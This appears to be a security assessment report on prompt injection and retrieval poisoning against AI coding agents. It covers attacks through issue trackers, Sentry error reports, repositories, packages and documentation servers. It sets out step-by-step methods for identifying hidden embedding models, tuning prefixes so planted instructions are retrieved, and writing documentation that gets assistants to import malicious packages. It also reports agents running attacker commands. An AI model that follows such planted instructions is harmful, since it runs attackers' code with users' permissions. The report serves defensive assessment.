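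Issue trackers work similarly. On a public project, anyone with an account can file a bug report, usually without prior review, and a programmer may then tell an agent to fix it. The agent reads the report and its comments, and may follow links in the report. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, describes a test by Singh, Yang and Chen at Concordia University, who generated 696 malicious variants of six issues from two real Python projects. The benchmark's headline attack success rate is 79%, but this covers only agents already told to work on the issue, not the chance that someone would tell them to. An earlier test in Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* used a single GitHub ticket to get Codex to download and run malware.

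Sometimes an assistant reads an issue that no programmer chose. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used Claude Code to sort each new issue automatically. *Clinejection* (Willison, 2026) summarises the researcher Adnan Khan's finding that this job copied the issue's title into the prompt of an agent that could run shell commands. Any GitHub user could therefore write to that prompt, with no review and almost no delay. An assessor should look for such jobs separately, since they do not appear in a log from a programmer's editor.

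Error logs are easy to overlook because they seem to come from the company's own software. Many websites send their errors to Sentry, an error-tracking service, using a key that is visible in the site's code. Sentry documents this key as safe to publish because it allows writing but not reading, but write access is enough for an attacker to influence an agent that reads the logs.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) gives the steps of an attack it calls "agentjacking":

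1. The attacker copies the public key and sends Sentry an invented error, with text that looks like Sentry's own advice on how to fix it.
2. A programmer asks an agent to deal with the unresolved errors.
3. The agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, which returns the invented error alongside the real ones.
4. The agent follows the advice and runs the attacker's package with the programmer's permissions.

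The invented error doesn't have to resemble the programmer's request. It only has to be among the errors that the server returns.

Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. These were possible targets, and Tenet does not claim that criminals attacked them. In what it calls controlled testing, more than 100 agents acted on errors that Tenet had injected, and it confirmed this at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the package the agents ran was Tenet's own. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports an 85% success rate in controlled tests, which applies once the agent has been told to work on the errors. Tenet, which sells security for agents, regards the problem as a limitation of the models that patching a setting would not fix.

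A programmer can also hand over a whole repository by asking an agent to get it running. Mozilla's 0DIN team demonstrated the risk with Claude Code on 25 June 2026, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026). 0DIN's *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* describes a repository with ordinary setup notes and no malicious code. During setup, a package stopped with an error message that included a command to run. Claude Code ran it as a routine repair. The command started a script that fetched a value from the domain name system (the internet's address directory) and executed it, giving the attacker control of the machine.

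Reviewing every file in that repository would not have revealed the harmful command, because the attacker kept it elsewhere and could change it without touching the repository. The agent acted on an error message, so the inventory has to include the output of programs the agent runs. 0DIN demonstrated this in a test, and SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* includes no reply from Anthropic.

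Asking an agent to check code for danger still exposes the agent to that code. The AI Now Institute built a test attack in which a user asks an agent to assess a third-party library, and instructions spread across the library's files lead the agent to run the attacker's code. A company that uses an agent to vet new packages should count those packages' authors among the people who can write to the agent's prompts.

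### Material that has to compete

Most of the remaining sources reach the assistant only if they score high enough in an index or match what an agent searches for. The shared repository is usually the largest of these. Employees can write to it, and on an open project so can anyone whose contribution a maintainer accepts. Reviewers look mainly for code that does the wrong thing, so they may approve a change that works correctly but affects the assistant, such as a renamed variable. An accepted change reaches colleagues' assistants after they next update their copies and the index refreshes. If a reviewer opens a contribution in an editor to try it out, the assistant can read it before it is accepted.

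Dependencies bring in code and comments from people the company has never met. A package's maintainers and anyone who takes over one of their accounts can write to it, and the public registries publish most new versions without a person reading them first. The campaign behind the package in Forever's case went unnoticed on npm for about two years. A change arrives when the project updates the package, so a project that pins exact versions gives others more time to find the problem. Products differ in whether the assistant reads installed packages. Many projects list the folder containing them in .gitignore, so Copilot's searches normally skip it.

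Even when a known company publishes documentation, it may not control everything the documentation refers to. In August 2026 researchers reported on llms.txt files, which some websites publish as a guide for language models. They found references to names that nobody had claimed on 120 domains, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*. Anyone who claimed one of these names could decide what an agent received when it followed the documentation, without editing the documentation itself. The researchers' own tracking code recorded installations by agents inside company networks. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes one of the researchers, Alon Hertz, as saying that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth". Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research, whose agents were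 involved, had not responded by publication.

Any registered user can usually post an answer on a question site, and most of the checking happens afterwards, through votes and complaints. An agent can read a new answer as soon as its search tool can find it. Pages on the open web may get no review at all. A page normally has to rank well in a search for an agent to reach it, but a link can take the agent there directly. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that many agents readily follow links, including harmless-looking ones in documents. An assessor who lists a trusted document should therefore also consider who controls the pages it links to.

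A company that builds its own knowledge base may fill it from a public dataset of code. The people who can write to it then include everyone whose code the dataset's makers collected, as well as the person who uploaded the dataset. Because the dataset is a snapshot, new text gets in only when the company rebuilds its knowledge base. This slows an attacker down, but it also means a poisoned item stays there after its original author or host has deleted it. The assessor needs the dataset's version and the date of the last rebuild, since the original repositories may no longer match what the company has indexed.

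### Documentation servers

A documentation server gives an agent up-to-date instructions for software libraries. One example, Upstash's Context7, has about 50,000 GitHub stars and more than 8 million npm downloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*. Context7 let library maintainers add custom instructions for AI assistants. Noma Labs, a security research team, found that an attacker could use this feature to send malicious instructions through a channel that programmers trusted.

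Such instructions mostly bypass the server's ranking of passages. The attacker's library still has to compete with others for the agent to request its documentation. The server then delivers the custom instructions with that documentation, even if they are irrelevant to the question. An assessor who tests only how the server ranks passages would miss them.

NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in Context7 up to version 2.1.2 that could let an attacker use a routine documentation request to steal credentials and delete files. Infosecurity Magazine calls the flaw critical, but Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75130* (2026) lists its severity as 6.4 out of 10, or medium. The scoring data also indicates that an attacker needs only low-level privileges.

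Updating Context7 leaves open the broader question of who checks the documentation. Backslash Security reviewed the service when it had about half as many stars and found that it gave libraries trust scores but left users to rely on the content at their own risk. For any such server, an assessor should ask who can register a library, whether a person reads what they submit, and whether the server sends anything besides the passages that match the query.

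### A filled-in inventory

This example uses an invented company that makes booking software for clinics and has 300 employees, 60 of them programmers. Its main code is private, but it publishes a small open-source library that customers use to connect their own systems. The programmers use Claude Code and Copilot. Their agents can read Sentry errors, customer tickets and a documentation server, and a separate tool retrieves examples from a public dataset of code.

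A maintainer reads every change to the open-source library, which the assessor had expected to be the weakest point, but the public can write to the tickets and error reports without review. The setup guide matters more than anyone had thought, because three contract writers can change it without approval and the project's CLAUDE.md imports it into every Claude Code session.

| Source | Who can write to it | Review before the assistant reads it | Delay | How it gets into the prompt |
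|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the main project | 60 programmers | One colleague approves | Next session after updating the local copy | Always loaded |
| Setup guide imported by CLAUDE.md | The programmers and three contract writers | None for the writers | Next session after updating the local copy | Always loaded |
| Instruction files elsewhere on a laptop | Any program that can create files there; for Downloads, possibly a website | None | Next session in a folder where the agent finds the file | Always loaded |
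| Attached files | Customers, suppliers, colleagues | Whatever the programmer happens to read | Immediate | Loaded when attached |
| Customer tickets | Anyone who fills in the web form | None | Minutes | Loaded when a programmer assigns the ticket to an agent |
| Sentry error reports | Anyone who copies the key from the company's website | None | Seconds | Loaded when an agent fetches unresolved errors |
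| Output of setup scripts and tests | Authors of the programs and of any data they fetch | Review of the company's own scripts only | Immediate | Loaded when the agent runs them |
| Main project's code | 60 programmers | One colleague approves | Next update of the local copy | Competes |
| Open-source library's code | Anyone, by proposing a change | One maintainer approves | After acceptance, or when someone tries out the proposal | Competes |
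| 900 installed packages | Their maintainers, or whoever takes over an account | An automatic scan for known malware | Weekly update | Competes; files a package creates can become instruction files |
| Public code dataset | Authors of the collected code and the uploader | A licence check | Rebuild every three months | Competes |
| Documentation server | Maintainers of registered libraries | The service's own checks, which the company has not seen | Next request | Passages compete; custom instructions arrive with them |
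| Public documentation, question sites and other web pages | Site owners and, on question sites, registered users | Varies; often only after publication | As soon as the agent can find the page | Competes in a search, or loads when the agent follows a link |

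## Testing whether an outsider can infer the ranking

Six of the sources in the clinic company's inventory have to compete for a place in the prompt. Text planted in one of them has no effect unless it outranks other text, so it helps an attacker to know how the assistant ranks. An outsider has four ways to find out:

| Method | What the outsider needs | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
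| Reading open source code | The code for the right version | Chunk sizes, number of results, prompt templates, default models | Settings the victim changed, and anything on the vendor's servers |
| Running the same product and recording its traffic | A copy or a subscription | Real prompts for projects the outsider chooses | Steps that happen after the text reaches the vendor |
| Identifying the embedding model from its results | The ability to send queries, and a list of candidate models | Which known model scores the items | Models that are not on the list |
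| Training a surrogate | Many queries and their results | An approximation of the ranking | The exact scores |

### Reading the code and rehearsing on a copy

OpenWebUI is an open-source program for chatting with a language model about a collection of documents. By default, it cuts documents into chunks of 1,000 characters that overlap by 100, and passes the top three to the model. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (Garra, Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) reproduces the program's instructions for writing search queries. A language model reads the last six messages and turns them into one to three broad queries, so an attacker who has read the code knows that the user's wording may never reach the retriever. Administrators can change these settings, so the code gives only a first guess at how a particular installation is set up.

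An attacker can study a closed product by recording what it sends. Štorek and colleagues placed a recording proxy between the editor and the vendor's servers. Where the editor had no proxy setting, they routed the whole machine's traffic through it. The recordings contained the exact prompt templates and the choice of model. For three products, they also included the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. It was 0.0 for Copilot's completions, 0.1 for its chat, 0.01 for Continue and 0.2 for Cody. At such low temperatures, the same prompt nearly always produces the same answer, so an attack that works on the attacker's machine will probably work on the victim's.

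The attacker in that study does not need a scoring formula. Issue trackers and feature requests show what a programmer is likely to build next, and the framework's conventions suggest where the code will go. In the demonstration, the victim was adding a search page to a project in Django, a Python web framework. Django projects normally keep such code in a file called views.py, and Copilot included the whole file as context. The attacker could therefore test changes to that file on a private copy until one worked. Companies tend to standardise on a few assistants, so an attacker has few setups to copy.

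This attacker had permission to commit code to the project, so they could read all of it. Someone without access can test the attack on the real code only if the project is public. The proxy also records only what crosses the connection. If the vendor's server searches an index and assembles the prompt, the attacker sees the answer but not which context was selected.

### Identifying the embedding model with TellTail

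TellTail, the method that Garra and colleagues developed, identifies a hidden embedding model by sending queries to the system that uses it. They distinguish three levels of access:

- The system shows the passages it found, in order of rank.
- It shows the top k passages in no particular order, as a chatbot might list its sources.
- It shows only the answer that a language model wrote from the passages.

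If the passages are visible, the attacker can use generic queries, which are the same for every candidate model:

1. Send 20 ordinary questions to the system and save every passage it returns.
2. Search the saved passages with each candidate model, using the same questions.
3. Count a match when the candidate's top k passages are identical to the system's, including their order if the system shows it.
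4. Accept a candidate only if it matches on every question. If exactly one candidate passes, name it. If several pass, give no verdict, and if none do, report the model as unknown.

The attacker can test a candidate embedding model without the full collection. Removing passages from a ranked list leaves the rest in the same order, so if the system ranks by embeddings alone, the right model will rank the saved passages in the same order as the system did, and the attacker can rule out a model as soon as its order differs.

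When the order of the passages is hidden, questions about one subject work much better than questions on unrelated subjects. Questions on unrelated subjects tend to have a few clearly relevant passages, and most models find the same ones. Twenty questions about one subject bring back many similar passages, and models disagree about which are best. With five unordered passages per question, the questions on one subject gave the right verdict about 95% of the time. Random questions never exceeded 58%, even with 50 passages.

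Model-specific queries work when the system shows few passages or none. For each candidate model, the attacker uses an optimiser to choose a string of tokens and adds it to an ordinary question. The string moves the question's vector close to an unrelated passage or topic under that model. If a question about George Washington brings back passages about Harry Potter, the candidate is probably the right one. The optimiser is not allowed to use words from the target passages or words with similar meanings, because those would move the vector under other models too.

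Each of these queries matches if the target passage appears among the results. If only the answer is visible, a second language model judges whether everything in the retrieved context was about the target topic. A candidate passes if more than half of its queries match.

Garra and colleagues tested 53 embedding models, of which the attacker had access to only 19:

| What the system shows | Queries sent | Correct verdicts |
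|---|---|---|
| At least two passages, in order | 20 generic | 53 of 53 (100%) |
| Three passages, unordered | 400, mostly model-specific | 50 of 53 (94.3%) |
| Only the answer | 190 model-specific | 49 of 53 (92.5%) |
| Only the answer, in OpenWebUI with query rewriting and a reranker | 190 model-specific | 44 of 53 (83.0%) |

The correct verdict was "unknown" for the 34 models outside the attacker's list. A method that always gave that verdict would score 64%, so the percentages should be compared with that baseline. The attacker still did well against it. Even if all four errors in the simpler answer-only test concerned models on the list, the attacker would have correctly named 15 of those 19 models.

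Some of the errors would hardly matter to an attacker. TellTail misidentified nomic-v1 as the closely related nomic-v1.5, but the queries tuned for nomic-v1.5 worked fully on nomic-v1. Planted text tuned for one would probably also work on the other.

### What changed in a complete application

The OpenWebUI test included components that most laboratory tests leave out. Its document collection combined a Harry Potter novel with computer science textbooks, and the attacker tried to make a question about an algorithm retrieve text from the novel. OpenWebUI split the documents using its default rule, which the attacker did not know. The retriever passed its top 100 chunks to a reranker, which chose three.

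The tuned queries still worked well after OpenWebUI split the novel into chunks. The attacker had tuned them on random passages from the novel, without knowing where OpenWebUI would cut it. When the researchers sent the queries straight to the intended retriever, 96.3% of them filled the top three places with chunks of the novel. The test used only one chunk size, so the result may not hold for a very different size.

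Query rewriting caused the largest drop in the share of queries that filled the top three places, to 84.2%, even though the attacker first sent a message asking the system to search for the next one word for word. Three of the 19 models accounted for 18 of the 23 queries that stopped working, and TellTail failed to identify those three models. A separate test showed that most queries fail when the tuned string is cut short. With only its first half, 35.3% of the queries still worked, and with only its first quarter, 2.1% did.

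Reranking had almost no effect. In 6,395 pairs of runs where the same search query reached the retriever with and without the reranker, the reranker never changed whether the novel filled all three places. For 134 of the 190 queries, all 100 chunks that reached the reranker came from the novel, so no reranker could have chosen anything else. The collection covers only two subjects, so a query that drifts away from computer science can only match the novel. This makes all-novel results more likely than they would be in a real project, and Garra and colleagues suspect that it also caused some of the six cases in which TellTail wrongly named a model that was not on the list.

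### Eliminating candidates by comparing results

Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) describe a simpler test in *Embedding Inference Attack*. The attacker sees an unordered set of k documents for each query, has the same document collection, and assumes that the hidden model is on the list of candidates. For each query, the attacker compares the system's results with a candidate's by Jaccard similarity (J), counting shared documents instead of shared words. J is 1 only when the sets are identical. Any lower value eliminates the candidate. In this invented example with k = 3, the numbers stand for documents:

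| | Results for query 1 | J | Results for query 2 | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's system | 1, 2, 3 | | 4, 6, 7 | |
| Model A | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 4, 6, 7 | 1 |
| Model B | 3, 1, 2 | 1 | 4, 7, 8 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 1, 2, 5 | 0.5 | 4, 6, 7 | 1 |
| Model D | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 6, 8, 9 | 0.2 |

Query 1 eliminates only C, because B differs from the system only in order. Query 2 eliminates B and D, which leaves A. Raelijohn and colleagues call the number of candidates a query eliminates its elimination score, so query 1 scores 1 and query 2 scores 2. A single query that scored 3 would have left only one candidate. If the assumption about the list is wrong, A may just happen to agree with the hidden model on these two queries.

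The researchers treated each of 13 open models in turn as the hidden one. They had a language model write one question for each document, 7,433 in all. With three results per question, 1,249 questions (17%) were each enough to distinguish all the models. With five results, 4,547 (61%) were, because a longer list has more places where two models can differ.

Odd inputs worked even better. The researchers tried 11 strings of random characters, 11 bare instructions and 11 questions about the system itself, and each one was enough to tell all the models apart. They then repeated the test with three embedding models in AnythingLLM, another program for chatting with documents. Its language model generally refused to answer random characters, but the attacker needed only the retrieved chunks, which the program still returned.

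Raelijohn and colleagues also report that the attack remains effective when the system has a reranker. Adding one raised the number of questions that separated all the models from 1,249 to 1,860 with three results, and from 4,547 to 4,877 with five. These counts are weaker evidence than they appear, because they show only that the reranked results differed from those of the wrong candidates, which the attacker ran without a reranker. A reranker also changes the right model's results, so the comparison might eliminate that model too. To avoid this, the attacker would have to identify and run the reranker as well. The OpenWebUI test is better evidence because it counted correct identifications.

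### Copying the ranking with a surrogate

An attacker who can't name the model can train an imitation of it. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this in *SentAttack* with nothing but lists of ten results:

1. Send a training query and save the ten documents returned.
2. Send each of those documents back as a new query, which produces up to 100 more results.
3. Train a small open model to score the first ten documents above both the documents from step 2 and the results of unrelated queries.

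Each training query therefore costs 11 requests. For one query q, the training reduces this loss:

loss = −log [ s(q, D⁺) / (s(q, D⁺) + s(q, Dₕ⁻) + s(q, Dᵣ⁻)) ]

D⁺ stands for documents from the first ten, Dₕ⁻ for documents from step 2, and Dᵣ⁻ for results of unrelated queries. The function s takes the exponential of each of the surrogate's similarity scores for a group, which makes them positive, and then adds them up. If the three sums are 6, 3 and 1, the fraction is 0.6 and the loss is 0.51. If training raises the fraction to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.11.

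Wei and colleagues then used the surrogate to rewrite web documents that had ranked outside the top ten. The rewriting moved 35.2% of them into the top ten, compared with 38.8% when the researchers used the real model. The attack was therefore only about a tenth less effective without any knowledge of the model. The researchers did not test code.

A surrogate can also imitate a retriever and reranker together. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks against Dense Retrieval Models* (2023) treats the two as one unit and trains the surrogate on their final list. Another approach requires the embedding vectors themselves. The attacker in *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) sends text to a commercial embedding service and trains a local model to produce similar vectors. This helps if the assistant uses a model that its maker also sells as a service, since the assistant itself would not normally reveal its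 vectors.

### Why a wrong guess can spoil an attack

Garra and colleagues point out that the differences that let an outsider identify an embedding model also limit attacks on it. If two models returned the same results for every query, an attacker couldn't tell them apart but wouldn't need to, because text tuned on one would rank equally high under the other. When models rank differently, text tuned on the wrong one may fail, but the attacker can use those differences to find the right one. Keeping the name of a well-known model secret therefore protects a vendor less than it seems to.

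The two effects need not be equally strong, though. One disagreement is enough to eliminate a candidate, but tuned text fails only if the models disagree about that particular text. In TellTail, for example, when the optimiser could use any words, its queries put the target passage in the top three 99.4% of the time on the intended model and 56.2% of the time on others. Blocking words related to the passage cut these figures to 91.4% and 3.0%. TellTail's queries therefore transfer badly largely because its designers chose to block those words.

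An attacker who wants planted text to work on many models would instead use the obvious words. In code, these are often easy to guess, since a request about a library usually names the library. An assessor should not assume, then, that keeping the embedding model secret will stop planted text. Measuring how much less effective such text is on a retriever it wasn't designed for is a separate task.

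### What countermeasures achieve

A vendor can discard results whose similarity to the query falls below a threshold. Raelijohn and colleagues measured how this affected their attack and ordinary searches. They scored the ordinary searches by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant passage is at the top, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place, then averages over all queries.

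| Similarity threshold | Questions that separate all 13 models (k = 3) | Search quality, e5-large-v2 | Search quality, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Search quality, LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,249 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.060 |
| 0.25 | 1,247 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.060 |
| 0.50 | 580 | 0.359 | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| 0.60 | 194 | 0.359 | 0.300 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 0.359 | 0.209 | 0.001 |

A threshold of 0.60 seems to work well for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, since it removes 84% of the separating questions and barely reduces search quality. The same threshold would ruin search quality for LaBSE, which scores most passages below 0.60. For e5-large-v2, even a threshold of 0.75 doesn't reduce search quality, but the system still returned 998.6 of 1,000 passages on average, so the threshold can hardly hide that model.

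The first column may also overstate the protection, because it counts only questions that separate every model at once, and an attacker can combine several questions that each rule out a few models. At thresholds of 0.50 and above, none of the odd inputs separated all the models any longer, but ordinary questions still did.

Hiding the retrieved passages defeats any test that compares them directly, but not TellTail, which was correct 92.5% of the time using only the answers. Hiding them also prevents users from checking where an answer came from. Adding random documents to the results would make the ranking harder to infer but could make the answers worse.

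Query rewriting offered some protection as a side effect in the OpenWebUI test, but it protected only a few models well. A vendor could also search its logs for TellTail's model-specific queries, many of which end in gibberish, though the 20 generic questions would not stand out. Garra and colleagues advise system designers not to treat the model's identity as a secret, and to defend against the attacks that become possible once it is known.

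### How far this applies to a code assistant

Neither identification study tested a code assistant. Their collections were web passages, medical and school questions, a novel and textbooks. TellTail's tests left out systems that combine embeddings with word overlap, so they don't cover a design like Sourcegraph's. Raelijohn and colleagues did not test different chunk sizes or closed models.

Both attacks also face a more basic obstacle, because they query the victim's own system and an outsider normally can't query a company's private repository index. But the outsider can buy the same product, connect it to their own project and run the tests there. The result carries over if the vendor uses one embedding model for all customers, which is likely but worth checking, since GitHub once varied Copilot's settings between users. If the vendor trained its own model, as Cursor did, a test against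 a list of public models should return "unknown". The attacker can still tune text by trial and error on the product they bought.

An attacker who buys a copy of the product can learn how it scores text, but not what other text in the victim's repository it will rank against the attacker's, so the attacker still doesn't know what score is needed to be selected. If the project is public, the attacker can copy the repository and find out.

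For the clinic company, the answer depends on the source. Anyone can query the documentation server and see the passages it returns. This is close to the setting of both studies, so the assessor should assume that an attacker can work out the server's ranking. Contributors to the public code dataset can download it, but they can't query the company's internal search tool and would have to guess its embedding model. The ranking of the main project's code is even harder for an outsider to infer, because they know neither the competing files nor the requests, but a contract writer with access to the repository doesn't have this difficulty.

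### Agents have no single ranking to infer

An agent that searches for itself chooses new search terms in each run, so there may be no fixed ranking for an outsider to infer. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) ran each task ten times with the same prompt and code. Token use varied greatly between runs, and the number of files read varied even more.

Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) examined how the search tool affects this in *The Devil Is in the Interface*. They ran three models on 65 real bug reports with six sets of tools, repeating each combination ten times, for 11,700 runs. They compared pairs of runs using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of the files read in either run that only one of them read. If two runs read eight files each and share six, they read ten different files between them. Only one run read each of the other four, so the distance is 4/10 =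 0.4.

Only one set of tools increased this distance for all three models. It let the agent describe what it was looking for in ordinary language, while a helper running the same model searched with text commands. The agents' early queries varied more than the search commands they wrote themselves, which led them to different files. They also found more of the relevant files and more irrelevant ones. The final repairs remained similar even when the agents had read different files.

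This makes a file only loosely related to the task a poor place for an attacker to plant text, because one run may open it and the next may not. A file that every successful repair has to change is probably more reliable, although Xu and colleagues did not measure how often agents read particular files. The newest models may also be more predictable than the ones in these tests. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites work which found that more accurate models tend to behave more consistently when they repeat a task, though that may not extend to which files they read.

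An assessor can measure how often the agent reads a file across repeated runs, instead of the file's rank. A reliable estimate needs more than a handful of runs. If an agent opens a file in 14 of 20 runs, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval extends from about 48% to 85%. An attacker with a subscription and a copy of the project can make the same estimate, but has to repeat it whenever the vendor changes the model or its tools.

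## Measuring whether planted text can reach the prompt

An attacker who knows how an assistant ranks text still has to write an item that ranks high enough to reach the prompt. In published tests, the success rate ranges from 0% to 100%. It depends mostly on whether the planted text is on the same subject as the request and how well the attacker can guess that request.

### The score a planted item has to beat

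Suppose an assistant scores items by cosine similarity and puts the top k into the prompt. A planted item p gets in for a request q if

cos(q, p) > s_k

where s_k is the score of the k-th best honest item. Take an invented request to parse a date, with k = 5 and honest items that score 0.84, 0.81, 0.78, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.69. The fifth-best scores 0.72, so that is the score to beat. A planted instruction to email the company's passwords to a stranger has nothing to do with dates and might score 0.15. A planted date parser that scores 0.74 gets in and pushes out the item at 0.72.

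Taking several places is harder. To take two of the five, both planted items have to beat 0.75, the fourth-best honest score, because only three honest items can stay. In general, an attacker who wants j places needs the j-th best planted item to beat s_(k−j+1). If there is a reranker, a planted item first has to be among the retriever's candidates, and then has to beat the k-th best honest item on the reranker's scores.

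Chang and colleagues call s_k the "corpus competition level" and found that their attack succeeded more often when it was lower. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the fifth-best genuine document scored about 0.64 on average, and the attack always succeeded. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the average was 0.75 for queries where the attack succeeded and 0.82 for those where it failed. The size of a collection made no clear difference. FEVER, with 5.4 million documents, was about as easy to attack as NFCorpus, with 36,000. A repository is therefore safer if it has plenty of code on the subject of the request, but not simply because it is large.

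An assessor can measure s_k without planting text by sending ordinary requests and recording the k-th score. Scores are comparable only within one embedding model because score distributions differ between models.

### Off-topic instructions need a tuned prefix

The planted text in Chang and colleagues' main test was an instruction for the model to answer "Yes" to everything. They took 100 queries from each of the 11 collections, planted one item per query and checked whether it was among the top five results. The instruction alone never reached the top five in any of the 1,100 queries, so the true success rate for queries like these is probably below 0.3%.

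The best earlier trick for an attacker who can't see inside the embedding model was to copy the expected query to the front of the planted text. This helped unevenly. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, it got the text into the top five for only about 20% of queries. Chang and colleagues replaced the copied query with a short prefix that a search program chooses, usually ten tokens long. In outline, the search works like this:

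1. Treat every token as equally likely at each position in the prefix.
2. Draw 5,000 random prefixes, attach each to the instruction, and measure how similar the result is to the target query.
3. Keep the prefixes that score best, and make their tokens more likely in the next draw.
4. Repeat for 30 rounds and use the best prefix found.

Statisticians call this the cross-entropy method. It needs only the vectors that the embedding model returns, so it works on a commercial service. The search makes at most 150,000 calls to the model, whereas trying every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary once at each of ten positions would take 500,000. One search costs $0.21 with small models from OpenAI or Voyage AI and up to $0.76 with one from Alibaba.

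The prefix brought the instruction into the top five for nearly all queries in most collections. MS MARCO and ArguAna were harder and typically needed a prefix of about 15 tokens to pass 80%. Chang and colleagues summarise this as near-100% retrieval across 11 collections and eight embedding models, but they ran the 11 collections with only one model and compared the eight models on only one collection of finance questions.

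### What the attacker has to know

The search assumes that the attacker knows the target query and can send text to the victim's embedding model. However, paraphrasing the queries lowered retrieval by less than 10% in most collections, and tuning the prefix on several paraphrases at once restored it.

Chang and colleagues also tested agents that searched a real mailbox and often rewrote the user's question first. In one of the tasks, text that began with a copy of the question reached the top five results in only 56% to 63% of trials, depending on the agent's model. Text with the tuned prefix reached the top five in at least 98% of trials in every task. This test used only ten questions, but it suggests that rewriting a question offers little protection.

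All these variations are still versions of the same request. To cover 500 different requests, an attacker would have to run 500 searches, for about $105 in total, and plant up to 500 items. The cost is trivial, but that many odd items are harder to get past a reviewer.

The embedding model matters more. A prefix tuned on a small Qwen model put the text in the top five for only 10% of queries when the victim used OpenAI's model. Prefixes tuned on OpenAI's model carried over much better, averaging 74% across the models tested. An attacker who can't identify the victim's model therefore has a better chance with a prefix tuned on a model whose prefixes also work on others.

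OpenAI's model was also sensitive to position. A prefix that reached 80% at the start of the text fell to almost nothing when the researchers moved it to the twentieth token. For most of the other models, the figure stayed above 50% wherever they put the prefix. In a code assistant, the rule for splitting files determines where the prefix lands within a chunk, so an attacker who guesses the rule wrong may lose the benefit.

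The wording that got a planted email selected did not stop its instruction from working. In a system of several cooperating agents that all used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the email was meant to make the agents run a script that stole login keys. It succeeded in 58% of trials when the researchers guaranteed it a place in the prompt, 72% with the tuned prefix and real retrieval, and 80% when they also added a copy of the question. The results varied so much between repetitions that the three rates may not differ. A single GPT-4o agent ran the script in only 2% to 4% of trials, so the number of agents mattered far more than the wording that got the email selected.

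Chang and colleagues did not test rerankers or systems that combine embeddings with word overlap, and acknowledge that either might weaken the attack. None of their 11 collections consists of code.

### Documentation that promotes a malicious package

*ImportSnare* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) studies an attacker who doesn't know programmers' requests in advance. The attacker picks a popular software package, publishes a malicious one with a similar name, and plants documentation that recommends it. If the assistant retrieves the documentation and follows it, the generated code imports the malicious package. The programmer may then install the package to clear the missing-package error.

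The attacker doesn't have the real requests, so it uses proxy queries, which are other people's questions about the same package. Ye and colleagues gave the attacker 80% of their programming questions and kept 20% for the test. No question appeared in both parts, but both came from the same sources, so the proxy queries were about as representative of the test questions as they could be.

The attacker prepares each document in five steps:

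1. Search a local copy of the collection with the proxy queries, and take a document that comes back.
2. List the proxy queries that returned it, about three on average.
3. Find a string of up to 20 tokens that raises the document's average similarity to those queries, and put it at the end of a line. This is the ranking part.
4. Next to the line that imports the real package, add a comment that recommends the malicious one as safer or more reliable. This is the persuasion part.
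5. Run the search from step 3 again for fewer rounds, because the new comment has changed the document's vector.

The search in step 3 requires access to an embedding model's internals, so the attacker runs one locally. For step 4, the researchers had eight language models write recommendations and translated them into eight languages. They kept the version that made a small local model most likely to write the malicious package's name. Preparing a document took about five to nine minutes for the Python packages.

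### Separating ranking from persuasion

Ye and colleagues define attack success as the share of test questions for which the generated code imports the malicious package. They compared their method with simpler versions, using GPT-4o-mini to write the code. In the table, "places" is the average number of poisoned documents among the ten the assistant retrieved.

| Ranking part | Persuasion part | matplotlib: places | matplotlib: success | pandas: places | pandas: success |
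|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | One plain recommendation | 2.95 | 19.4% | 2.70 | 14.0% |
| HotFlip, an older method | One plain recommendation | 4.69 | 38.7% | 4.70 | 26.7% |
| None | Text from a jailbreaking method | 3.40 | 0.0% | 2.94 | 2.3% |
| The new method | Text from a jailbreaking method | 7.27 | 8.1% | 7.06 | 12.8% |
| The new method | The new method | 7.42 | 67.7% | 6.87 | 36.0% |

With the plain recommendation, better ranking roughly doubled the success rate for both packages. But ranking alone achieved little. For matplotlib, the last two versions both filled more than seven of the ten places, yet one succeeded 8.1% of the time and the other 67.7%. The jailbreaking method produces near-gibberish, which did not work on a model it wasn't tuned for.

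A separate ablation, in which the researchers removed or reordered parts of the method, supports the same conclusion. The ranking part raised the documents' positions, and the persuasion part raised the share of answers that imported the package. Adding the persuasion part undid some of the ranking gain, which the second search restored. Running the first search for longer did not have the same effect. An assessor who edits a test document should therefore measure its rank again afterwards.

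Across the 12 malicious names tested in Python, the version with no ranking part still took between 1.4 and 3.0 of the ten places, simply because its documents were about the right package.

### Results by language and model

Ye and colleagues tested eight Python packages under 12 malicious names, five Rust packages and four JavaScript packages. The ranges show the lowest and highest result in each language.

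| | Python | Rust | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned share of the whole collection | 0.02–0.21% | 0.10–0.27% | 0.81–2.81% |
| Poisoned documents in the top ten | 4.0–7.4 | 3.9–9.4 | 1.7–2.7 |
| Success with GPT-4 Turbo | 0–26.7% | 5.6–28.6% | 0–4.7% |
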